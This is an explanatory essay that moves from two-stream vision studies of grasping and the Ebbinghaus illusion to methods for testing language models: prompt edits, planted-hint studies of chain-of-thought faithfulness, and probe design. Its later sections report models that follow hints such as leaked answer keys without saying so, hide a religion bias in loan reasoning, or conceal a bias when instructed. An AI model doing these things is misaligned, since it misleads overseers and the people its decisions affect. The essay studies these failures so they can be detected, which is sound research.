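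Whitwell and colleagues' 2014 review favours the second. DF's scans show damage at the border of the parietal and occipital lobes, and the damage has grown since her first scan. People appear to need this dorsal region to reach for things in their peripheral vision. The region further forward that controls grasping still becomes active when she grasps. MH, a patient with optic ataxia and damage in the same border region, had trouble adjusting his grip only when he also had to reach, which suggests that reaching and grasping can fail separately within the dorsal stream.

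This preserves the account by making it finer-grained, and the scans give some independent support for the change. But it also means DF is not a case of an isolated, fully working dorsal stream. Optic ataxia can affect central vision as well, so the contrast between DF and patients such as RV still holds there. JS, another patient with ventral damage, also grasped objects accurately without being able to judge their shape, so DF is not the only evidence for the claim.

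### Grasping an illusion

Experiments on healthy people avoid the problem of brain damage that isn't confined to one region. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc looks larger inside a ring of small circles and smaller inside a ring of large ones. If the dorsal stream computes size separately, the ring might distort a person's judgement of the disc's size without affecting how wide they open their hand to grasp it.

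Salvatore Aglioti, Joseph DeSouza and Goodale tested this in 1995 with 14 people. They placed a thin disc inside each of two Ebbinghaus rings, side by side. Participants picked up the disc on one side if the two looked equal in size and the disc on the other side if they looked different. Their choice showed what they perceived, and how wide they opened their hand showed what size they had prepared to grasp. The illusion affected their choices, but the hand opening seemed to depend on the disc's real size.

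In the original study, the hand opened 1.6 mm wider for discs that looked larger, with a standard error of 0.36 mm. *How prism adaptation reveals the distinct use of size and positions* puts this at about 65% of the illusion's effect on judgement. Many later writers nevertheless took the study as proof that the hand is immune to the illusion.

Volker Franz and colleagues argued in 2000 that the remaining difference came from a difference between the tasks. Participants judged size by comparing two discs that the illusion distorted in opposite directions, but they grasped only one disc. Comparing the two discs directly produces an illusion about 50% larger than the sum of the effects found by comparing each disc separately with a neutral one. If judgement and grasping used the same distorted size, the effect on grasping should therefore be $1/1.5$, or 67%, of the effect on judgement, which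 is very close to Aglioti's 65%.

Many later studies asked participants to show the disc's size with finger and thumb, as DF had done with the blocks. This causes a problem of scale, because people exaggerate. In one study, each extra millimetre of real size added about 1.6 mm to the gap they showed. An illusory millimetre should then also add 1.6 mm, which makes the illusion look larger than it does in a grasping task. Franz and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the slope. As a percentage of the disc's size $t$, the corrected effect is

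$$i_{\mathrm{corr}} = \frac{i_{\mathrm{raw}}}{s} \times \frac{100}{t}$$

where $i_{\mathrm{raw}}$ is the measured effect in millimetres and $s$ is the slope for that task.

Goodale's group explained the effect on the hand differently. In the usual display, the small circles sit close to the disc and the large ones sit further away. Fingers fit into the wide gap but not the narrow one, so people may open their hands wider to clear the small circles, as if they were obstacles. Two small studies of this idea had given opposite results.

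### The four-laboratory study

Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016) tried to resolve this conflict in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*. Reviewers approved the design and analysis plan before data collection began, and four laboratories tested 144 people, 36 in each. The researchers varied the size of the circles and their distance from the disc separately. Near circles of any size should make the hand open wider if the circles act as obstacles, whereas small circles should do so if the illusion affects the hand.

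| Circles around the disc | Gap between circles and disc | Mean widest opening of the hand |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 3–5 mm | 69.12 mm |
| Small | 11–13 mm | 68.53 mm |
| Large | 3–5 mm | 68.03 mm |
| Large | 11–13 mm | 67.97 mm |

The second and third rows matter most because the two explanations make opposite predictions there. The hand opened half a millimetre wider for the small, distant circles than for the large, near ones ($p = 0.008$), as expected if the illusion affects grasping. In the traditional comparison, between the first and last rows, the difference was 1.15 mm. Dividing by the slope for grasping, 0.92, gives 1.25 mm, or about 4% of a 30 mm disc. After the same correction, the effect on ordinary size judgements was almost identical ($p = 0.94$ for the difference). The effect on grasping is only about half the standard deviation between people, so a study with 14 or 18 participants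 could easily miss it.

Kopiske and colleagues also reversed the test by finding, for each person, two discs of different sizes that looked equal inside their rings. On average these measured 30.63 mm inside large circles and 29.48 mm inside small ones, a difference of 3.9%. If the hand followed real size, it should have opened correspondingly wider for the larger disc. After correction, the difference in hand opening was only 1.0% and not significant. People's judgements differed by the same amount, because the discs did not look perfectly equal.

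The evidence from individual differences is weaker. If judgement and grasping share one estimate of size, people who see a strong illusion should also show a strong effect in their grip. Five of the nine correlations were significant, but all were modest, and the planned Bayesian analysis favoured the absence of a correlation in five cases. A later analysis, with a more suitable assumption about how large the correlations could be, gave more support to the shared estimate. Grip measurements are so noisy that even 144 people are too few to settle this.

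Robert Whitwell and Goodale replied that the study was not a proper test because it showed only one ring at a time, rather than two side by side as in 1995. Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues answered in *Do visual illusions affect grasping?* (2016) that Goodale's own group had used single rings in 2001 and called the results compelling. They also pointed out that their critics now accepted two of the study's findings: that a single ring affects the hand about as much as it affects judgement, and that obstacles do not explain why.

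### Experiments since 2020

Whitwell, Garach and colleagues (2023), in *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion*, ran the test with two rings and addressed several earlier criticisms. Participants picked up the disc after estimating its size, so both tasks gave them the same touch feedback, and the researchers corrected for slope. The discs had to differ by 2.6 mm on average to look equal. Participants' finger-and-thumb estimates showed an illusion of about that size, but how wide they opened their hand when grasping showed none.

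The researchers also tracked participants' eyes and found that, before responding, people looked back and forth between the two discs less when they were about to estimate a size than when they were about to grasp. This result makes one version of Franz's argument less likely, namely that the illusion is weaker for grasping because people look at both discs when they judge but only at the target when they grasp. However, where people look is an imperfect guide to what they attend to.

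The study recruited 24 people, and its statistics imply that 19 entered the analysis. That sample is small but probably large enough to detect an effect like Aglioti's. In earlier studies, the effect on grip varied between people with a standard deviation of about 1.9 mm. With 19 people, the standard error would be 0.44 mm, less than a third of Aglioti's 1.6 mm effect. The 2023 result therefore supports the two-stream account but conflicts with the 1995 measurements that first made the illusion famous as evidence for it. The obvious next step would be to test the two-ring display on the scale of Kopiske's study, which nobody seems to have done.

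Results with other illusions give the two-stream account more support, but they also have another possible explanation. *Why some size illusions affect grip aperture* (Smeets, Kleijn and colleagues, 2020) describes an illusion that changed people's judgements of size by about 10% but did not affect their grasping, for small or large objects. The researchers suggest that grasping doesn't use size at all. A person picking up an object has to move each finger to a position on its edge, and an illusion can change the object's apparent size without changing where its edges appear to be. The Ebbinghaus illusion may be unusual in distorting perceived positions as well. On this view, judgement and grasping can differ because they need different information, even if no separate pathway holds an undistorted estimate of size.

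Some researchers have tried to equalise the tasks by having people handle two objects at once, one with each hand. *A double dissociation between action and perception in bimanual grasping* used pairs in which the shorter object looked longer, and reports that this illusion affected grasping and estimating differently. But according to Whitwell and colleagues' 2023 paper, not every study of this kind found such a dissociation when people could not see their hands and the objects throughout the reach.

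### Making two measures comparable

A researcher can interpret a gap between two measures only if both require the same information. Aglioti's participants compared two discs in one task and grasped a single disc in the other. If Smeets and colleagues are right, even perfectly matched tasks would not meet this requirement, because people judge a disc by its size but grasp it using positions.

The judging and grasping tasks should also give people the same feedback. DF's poor estimates became much stronger evidence once she had made them even when she picked up the block after each one. *Bimanual grasping does not adhere to Weber's law* made the same check in people with normal sight and found that their estimates still followed a different pattern from their grasps. Touch may also explain some disagreements between studies. *Grasping of Real-World Objects Is Not Biased by Ensemble Perception*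 found that perception did not bias people's grasps of solid objects, although an earlier study with flat images had found a bias early in the movement.

Two measures of perception can also disagree with each other. Without the correction for slope, Kopiske's study would have found a significant gap between grasping and estimating with finger and thumb. But in five comparisons out of six, it would also have found one between those estimates and ordinary size judgements, even though both sides regard both measures as perception. Most of the gaps between the two perceptual measures disappeared after the correction. A 1998 experiment that Goodale's side considers its best evidence has the same problem, because the illusion was 4.7 mm by one perceptual measure and 2.4 mm by the other. When two measures of perception differ that much, it is hard to attribute a gap between perception and action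 to separate pathways.

The same precautions apply when a researcher compares what a language model does with what it says. If a model edits a file only when the file is recent, but gives the wrong answer when asked for the file's exact date, the two tests require different information. It would be fairer to ask the model whether the file is recent, at the same point in the same prompt and with any tool results it had when it acted.

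## Testing a model's behaviour and comparing it with what the model says

A researcher can test whether a file's age affects what a model does with it by changing only the date in the prompt, which is called a *counterfactual prompt edit*. If the model then behaves differently, it was using the date or something that depends on the date, and the researcher can check whether the model mentions the date when it explains its behaviour. The method doesn't require access to activations, so outsiders can use it on models whose internals are private.

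### Changing one feature

The researcher chooses a feature of the prompt and a behaviour to count, such as deleting the file, and writes two versions of the prompt that differ only in that feature. Each version has to run many times, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) ran a single prompt containing the word "horrible" 100 times and got both positive and negative texts. With one run of each version, a difference could easily be chance. With many, the researcher can compare how often the behaviour occurs:

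$$\Delta = p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{edited}}$$

The last step is to find out what the model says influenced its answer. The researcher can read the reasoning the model wrote before answering, ask it an open question afterwards, or ask whether a particular edit would change the answer. A question about a particular edit is the easiest to score, because running the edit gives the correct reply. But the question names the feature, so it can't show whether the model would have mentioned the feature unprompted. Some researchers instead ask the model to propose an edit that would change its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found these proposals unreliable and advises testing them in a new conversation, where the model's earlier answer can't affect the result.

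### An example with counts

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used CHIVE, an automated pipeline for such experiments, to find a prompt edit that nearly eliminated an error by the model Gemma-3-27B. Gemma had to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). Given 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically giving it as 2 to 9. When the prompt called the parameters a and b instead, Gemma made the error in 1 of 30.

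The difference is $26/30 - 1/30 = 0.833$, or 83 percentage points. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.867 \times 0.133}{30} + \frac{0.033 \times 0.967}{30}} \approx 0.070,$$

so a 95% confidence interval runs from $0.833 - 1.96 \times 0.070$ to $0.833 + 1.96 \times 0.070$, or from 70 to 97 points. This formula is unreliable when a rate is close to zero. Newcombe's method, which combines a separate interval for each rate, gives 62 to 92 points. On either calculation, the parameter names caused most of the errors.

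One edit doesn't show why the names mattered, since "a" and "b" are also shorter and vaguer than "max" and "min". In further edits, "upper" and "lower" also caused the error but "multiplier" and "offset" did not, so Gemma seems to have inferred the range from names that suggest one. A researcher can then ask Gemma whether renaming the parameters would change its description, knowing that the right answer is yes.

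An edit that should make no difference is also worth running. Karvonen and colleagues found that trivial rewording could change the name of a story's heroine from "Sarah" to "Anna". If the behaviour is that unstable, a shift after the edit of interest is weak evidence about the feature.

### Small effects across many inputs

With thirty responses per version, a researcher can detect an effect as large as Gemma's but not one much smaller. When both rates are near one half, the confidence interval for the difference between them extends 25 points either side of the estimate. For a difference of 3.7 points, the researcher would need about 1,400 responses per version for the interval to exclude zero.

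*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found a difference of that size in tests of seven models on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Its pipeline shows a language model 30 of the inputs and asks it to propose features that might affect the decision. The pipeline then writes two versions of each input, one that promotes the feature and one that removes or reverses it. A second model checks the edits for unintended changes, and this check removed 42% of the proposed features.

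Comparing the two versions of the same application removes the variation between applicants. Let $b$ be the number of applications that the model approves only in the first version and $c$ the number it approves only in the second. The effect across $n$ applications is $(b-c)/n$. McNemar's test asks whether $b$ and $c$ differ by more than chance, using

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

The pipeline discards applications that get the same decision twice. For the flipped decisions, it counts how often the reasoning cites the feature as a reason. Dismissing the feature as "not a factor" counts as citing it, but repeating a fact from the application does not.

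Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from majority religions, across 2,500 applications ($p \approx 9 \times 10^{-7}$). Where the decision changed between the two versions of an application, the model cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of responses. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

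Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the method on Gemma-3-27B after instructing it to favour certain applicants. When they told Gemma to keep the bias out of its reasoning, the method detected 34 of 40 biases. It missed the other six because it wrongly counted ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the bias. This 85% sensitivity probably applies only to biases strong enough to pass a strict statistical test.

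### Planted hints

To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers usually add a hint to a multiple-choice question that points to a wrong answer. They then find the cases where the model switches to that answer and check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an early version in which the answer choices were reordered to favour one option. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that option and never mentioned the reordering. In 2025, researchers found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

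*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model. The table covers the five kinds of hint that add text to the prompt.

| Hint | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
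| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question's metadata contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Overall, the models acknowledged 69.7% of these influences in their reasoning, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. In the remaining 3,115 cases, about a tenth of all runs with these hints, the model followed the hint to a wrong answer and a reader of its reasoning would not have learned why.

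These percentages depend heavily on the scoring. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, the second method gave 97.3% and the judge gave 53.9%, perhaps because reasoning can name the professor and still present the answer as the model's own conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Young's judge, nearly double its 2025 result. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. A rate is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the hint and the scoring rule.

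The result also depends on which text the researcher reads. Reasoning models write a long working text before the answer that the user sees. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the two texts separately in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint. In 55.4% of them, keywords related to the hint appeared in the working text but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its working texts but in none of its 819 answers. Keyword searches can count a word like "evaluation" that appears by accident, and they can miss a paraphrase, but these errors are unlikely to produce a gap that wide.

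Counting switched answers can overstate a hint's effect because, as *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes, a model may give the hinted answer when it would have given it anyway. If a model picks the hinted option in 10% of runs without the hint and 40% with it, up to a quarter of the hinted answers in the second case would be unrelated to the hint, and the model would have no influence to acknowledge in those runs. Young set the models to choose the most likely word each time, which reduces this problem but doesn't always remove it. Running the question repeatedly with and without the hint would measure it.

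Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* tested models without them, using pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", asked separately. Models sometimes gave plausible arguments for answering yes to both questions. The paper found contradictions or similar faults in 16.3% of question pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.0% for ChatGPT-4o and 5.3% for DeepSeek-R1.

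### Is an omission a failure?

A model can leave out an influence without giving a false account. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that written reasoning will always leave something out because it has to compress a large computation into a few sentences. They sampled 128 responses per question to see whether models would eventually mention the hint. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it was close to 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for two others. For hints in metadata or visual marks, the chance hardly rose with more samples.

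This result is less reassuring than it sounds. If each response had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 responses would mention it 89% of the time, but someone who read only one response would see no mention of it 87% of the time. The automatic judge was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the responses it marked as mentioning the hint actually did, and judging 16 responses gives it more chances to make that error.

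Their other experiment is more convincing. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing the professor hint, but that did not mention it, and gave it to the model together with the question alone. Writing $x$ for the question, $c$ for the reasoning written without the hint, $c_h$ for the reasoning written with it and $p_h$ for the probability of the hinted answer, they measured the average of

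$$p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c).$$

This was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the reasoning carried some of the hint's influence and was not just made up afterwards. But nobody could have learned from the reasoning that a professor's opinion was involved.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* accepts that hint tests may overstate the problem but treats any notable amount of unfaithful reasoning as dangerous. The evaluation group METR is less concerned. It argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the chain of thought may still hold enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice, and prefers to think of it as a scratchpad for difficult work than as a record of every influence. That view is reasonable for tasks a model can't do without writing out the steps. It is less reassuring for loan applications,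 because a model can take an applicant's religion into account without writing anything down.

A model might also leave information out because it is irrelevant. That can't fully explain the omissions in the hint studies, because they count only cases where the answer changed to the hinted one, and in most of those the hint did matter. The model may be unable to tell that the hint mattered, or it may be able to tell and still not mention it. The omission looks the same either way, so to distinguish the two, the researcher has to ask again in a way that makes the omitted information relevant.

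### A yellow star on an X-ray

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, did this with images. The experiment copies a famous one in which people counting basketball passes fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. Shin put a yellow star or a faint disc on the left or right of 12 chest images and showed them to four models. In one condition, Shin asked the models to count the pairs of ribs carefully, and in the other, to describe everything in the image, including anything unexpected.

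While counting, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, while Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned it in 50% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 54%. When asked for a full description, the four models reported it in 79% to 96% of cases. On images with no added object, no model invented one while counting, but GPT-4o did so in 36% of its full descriptions, so some of its reports there came from a tendency to report something. Shin corrected for this with $d'$, the same measure vision scientists used for patient GY, and found values between 1.38 and 2.32, which shows that the models could tell when an object was there.

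The gap was just as large in text. Shin wrote 64 radiology reports that described a lung nodule alongside a life-threatening finding such as a collapsed lung. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the other finding in 8% of cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the four models, mentioned it in 53%. All four mentioned it almost every time when asked for all significant findings.

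One objection is that the models were doing as they were told. Shin replies that the people who missed the gorilla were also following an instruction. The comparison isn't quite fair, because experimenters asked those people afterwards whether they had noticed anything, and many said no. Shin compared separate conversations and never asked a model about the star after it had counted the ribs. The full descriptions show that the models could report the star, but not whether information about it was available to a model during the count. The experiment also doesn't test whether the star affected the count.

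So the objection is largely right about the cause of these omissions, and the models were able to report what they left out. In the medical cases, leaving it out was still bad judgement about relevance, because a doctor would want to know about a collapsed lung. Claude Opus 4.8 did better, mentioning the dangerous finding in 96% of cases even when the prompt forbade it. Shin also gave GPT-4o mini's incomplete reports to a second model with instructions to look for omissions. The second model recovered the missing finding in all 24 cases and raised a false alert in 3 of 24 reports that had nothing to find.

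### Characters who know too much

A model can also use information while correctly stating that the information should not be available. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had models speak as characters in a game. The prompt contained a remark that the model's character could not have heard, or could not have understood because it was in a foreign language. Another character then asked about the remark.

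A character might mention a warehouse by luck, so each scene had a twin that differed only in the object and place that the remark revealed. Zhang measured

$$D = (\text{share of replies naming this scene's fact}) - (\text{share naming the twin's fact}).$$

A guess is equally likely to match either scene, so guesses cancel out. Across 11 models with publicly available weights, $D$ was 66.7 points for speech in a language the character did not know and 72.2 for speech it could not hear. In a separate conversation, Zhang asked each model whether the character could have understood the foreign speech. Ten of the 11 answered correctly for at least 87% of scenes, and in the scenes where the models were right, $D$ was still 68.4 points. Sometimes a single reply both denied understanding the speech and used its content, as when a character said it couldn't understand a word and then mentioned the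 parking lot.

The hidden facts affected the characters' choices as well as their words. When characters chose between two places to search, changing the hidden fact shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points. This is good evidence that the models used the fact, and a researcher who had only asked what the character knew would have missed it. The models could report the information, since the remark was in the prompt and they could translate it. They also knew the rule about what the character could perceive, but they did not apply it. Five of the six commercial models that Zhang tested did, with shifts below 10 points. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, fell from 26 points to 3 when it reasoned for longer.

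### Words on the tip of the tongue

People who can't recall a word often know that they would recognise it. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in six language models by asking them to name words from definitions. They counted a failure only if the model missed the word in all 21 attempts, which happened for 15% to 29% of the English words, depending on the model. The models could still pick most of these words out of four options.

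Multiple choice is weak evidence, because a model can work out which option fits the definition. The researchers therefore gave the models the word's first letter and asked again. In twenty more attempts without the letter, the models produced the English word 11.2% of the time, compared with 61.6% when given the correct letter and 4.8% when given a wrong one. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times to a definition of "unilateralism", then gave the right word in all 20 attempts when told that it began with "u". The experiment can't fully distinguish whether the model retrieved a word it already had or searched for one that fitted both clues.

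The researchers then tested three ways to predict these failures before the model named a word. They asked each model to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it could pick the word out of four options. They also asked the question in yes/no form and recorded the probability the model gave to the token "Yes", and they trained a probe on the model's activations. They scored each measure by how often it ranked a word the model could name above one it couldn't, so guessing would score about 0.5. The probe and the "Yes" probability both scored reliably above 0.5. The stated ratings scored between 0.50 and 0.59, even after the researchers reworded the question to get a wider spread of answers.

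The rating question asked about recognising the word, while the score was for naming it, which breaks the previous section's rule about matching the two tasks. This mismatch can't be the full explanation, though, because the "Yes" probability came from the same question and did better. A more serious doubt is that the probes may have picked up how hard a word is in general, rather than what the particular model could retrieve. A word's average failure rate across the other five models predicted failure better than any probe did.

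### What prompt edits miss

Editing a prompt tests only the features that someone thought to change. Arcuschin and colleagues widened the search by having a model propose features, and found that QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, which earlier researchers had not tested. But their pipeline still misses any feature the model doesn't propose. It can also miss a feature that the model under test can infer from other details in the prompt. If a researcher changes the first name on a CV that also lists a women's college, the model can still infer the applicant's gender from the college.

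Averages hide effects that cancel out. If a feature raises approval by 20 points for half the applicants and lowers it by 20 for the rest, the average effect $\Delta$ is zero although the model uses the feature every time. The published figures for religion and loans imply that about 350 decisions flipped, roughly 220 in favour of minority religions and 130 against. Some of these flips may be random, because the researchers sampled only one response to each version. Sampling each version repeatedly would separate random flips from real effects in opposite directions.

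Rare inputs are even harder to test. If a feature matters for one application in 10,000, a random sample of 2,500 has only a 22% chance of including such a case. When a behaviour never appears in $n$ independent runs, its true rate could be as high as about $3/n$. Xia and colleagues note that in their own test, 20 samples without the right word are compatible with a true rate of 14%. A later section discusses how much researchers can conclude from such results.

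A model may also use a feature in one task and ignore it in another. The effects of Spanish, fluent English and a formal writing style were not consistent across hiring, loans and admissions. The layout of the prompt can matter too. In one of Zhang's formats, Gemma-4-31B never revealed what its character could not have heard. When Zhang changed only how the prompt presented the state of the scene, $D$ rose from 0 to 62 points, and from 0 to 96 on a second set of scenes.

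## Training a probe and finding out why it fails

Prompt edits reveal only information that changes a model's behaviour. A researcher with access to the activations can train a probe to look for information in them directly, including information that never affects an answer. The researcher still has to choose what to look for, as with prompt edits. A probe is also a small model, so it can learn something other than the chosen property, or fail to learn that property even when the activations encode it.

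### From a property to a tested probe

Training a probe starts with a definition of the property and a set of labelled inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Many harmless requests also mention hacking, so the training data included some that look like attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Without these examples, a probe could do well by detecting the topic alone.

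The researcher then chooses a layer and a token position. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model had written anything, whether it would solve a maths or coding problem. They compared different layers and several tokens at the end of the prompt using five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training data into five parts, fits the probe on four and scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for scoring. The final test needs separate data, because the best score among many layers is partly due to luck.

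The usual way to fit a linear probe is logistic regression. For an activation $h$, the probe gives the property a probability of $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. With labels $y_i$ of 1 or 0, training looks for the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The last term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents of the training data. Ridge regression, which *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses, fits the labels by least squares with a similar penalty and has an exact solution,

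$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y,$$

where each row of $X$ is an activation and $Y$ holds the labels.

Finally, the researcher tests the probe on inputs it has not seen, including new kinds of input. A common score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random example with the property above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The score is more informative alongside those of predictors that use only the text. On maths problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues' linear probe for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 0.84, while a predictor based on word frequencies scored 0.64 and one based on question length scored 0.61.

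### Controls against false alarms

A high score can come from the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this that researchers still use. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which label goes with which word. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as

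$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large non-linear one could have achieved its score mostly by memorising words. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes individual words easier to identify.

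A control has to preserve any shortcut in the data that a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when transplanted. Activations from early in the reasoning did so more often, so a probe could score well just by identifying the position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels scored higher than the control by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had detected more than position.

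Another control trains the same probe on an untrained network with random weights. In early studies, the probe's accuracy on the untrained network was often close to its accuracy on the trained one, which suggested that probes were learning the tasks themselves. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) traced much of this to the test data. In one part-of-speech dataset, about 90% of the test items had also appeared in the training data, always with the same label, so a probe could memorise the answers. When such items were removed from a dataset for grouping words into phrases, a linear probe's accuracy fell by 12% on the trained language model BERT and by 25% on an untrained copy.

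Even with clean data, a probe can do as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated inputs that depended on two hidden coordinates. Once the network had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered the coordinates equally well from its activations before and after training. A wide random network computes so many different functions of its input that some weighted sum of them will match almost any smooth property. They therefore also predicted the activations from the coordinates. In a network of 1,024 units, the coordinates explained about 20% of the variation in the untrained activations and, with a strong penalty on large weights during training, 99% in the trained ones. This tests whether a property accounts for most of the variation in a layer, but a model could easily use a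 property that accounts for very little of it.

These controls can themselves cause misses. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model, and the probe scored 74% on a control task. Judged by selectivity, it would be the worst probe in the study, although another test had suggested it was the best. The control task's random labels depend on which word is present, and activations also encode that, so a high control score is not always due to the probe itself.

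### Conditional probing and usable information

Subtracting a baseline's score can also hide information. Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* gives the example of a sentence that uses "record" as both a noun and a verb. A baseline probe that sees each word without its context labels 75% of the words correctly, because it has to treat both uses of "record" alike. A hypothetical representation encodes only the words whose part of speech in this sentence is not their usual one. A probe on that representation alone would score 25%, 50 points below the baseline, even though the representation supplies exactly the information the baseline lacks.

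Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives the second probe both sources. With $R$ for the representation and $B$ for the baseline, it measures

$$\mathrm{Perf}([R;B]) - \mathrm{Perf}(B).$$

In the example this is $100\% - 75\% = 25$ points.

If performance means the probability a probe gives to the right labels, measured on a log scale, this difference estimates *usable information*. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of probes the researcher is willing to use, such as all linear ones. The uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains after the best of them has read $R$ is

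$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R) = \min_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f(R)[Y]\big],$$

where $f(R)[Y]$ is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. The usable information that $R$ adds to $B$ is then

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R, B).$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, this becomes ordinary mutual information, which processing cannot increase, so no layer could contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself. But usable information can increase from layer to layer, because a layer can make hard-to-extract information readable by a simple probe. When Hewitt and colleagues applied the measure to ELMo, the first layer's advantage for parts of speech shrank by about half.

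### Information that no linear probe can read

Researchers have studied probes' misses less than their false alarms. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the field up to 2021, quotes early studies that took a probe's low accuracy to mean the information was absent. Hewitt argues that a probe's score is only a lower bound on what can be read from the activations, since a better method may exist.

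The simplest case, mentioned earlier, is a property that depends on whether two numbers have the same sign. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are each 1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the property is that they differ. Logicians call this *exclusive or*, or XOR. A linear probe computes a score $s(a,b) = w_1a + w_2b + c$ and answers "different" when the score is positive. Whatever the weights,

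$$s(1,1) + s(-1,-1) = 2c = s(1,-1) + s(-1,1).$$

To get all four cases right, both scores on the left would have to be zero or less and both scores on the right above zero, which is impossible because the two sides have equal sums. A linear probe's best possible accuracy is therefore three cases out of four, or 75%.

Ordinary training doesn't even find that solution. With labels of 1 for "different" and −1 for "same", the products of $a$ with the labels sum to zero across the four cases, and so do those of $b$. This makes $X^\top Y$ zero in the ridge formula, so all the weights are zero and the probe does no better than chance. Logistic regression gives the same result. Yet a probe with two hidden units can compute

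$$\max(0,\, a-b) + \max(0,\, b-a),$$

which is 0 when the numbers match and 2 when they differ. The activation therefore contains one bit of usable information for this small non-linear probe and none for a linear one.

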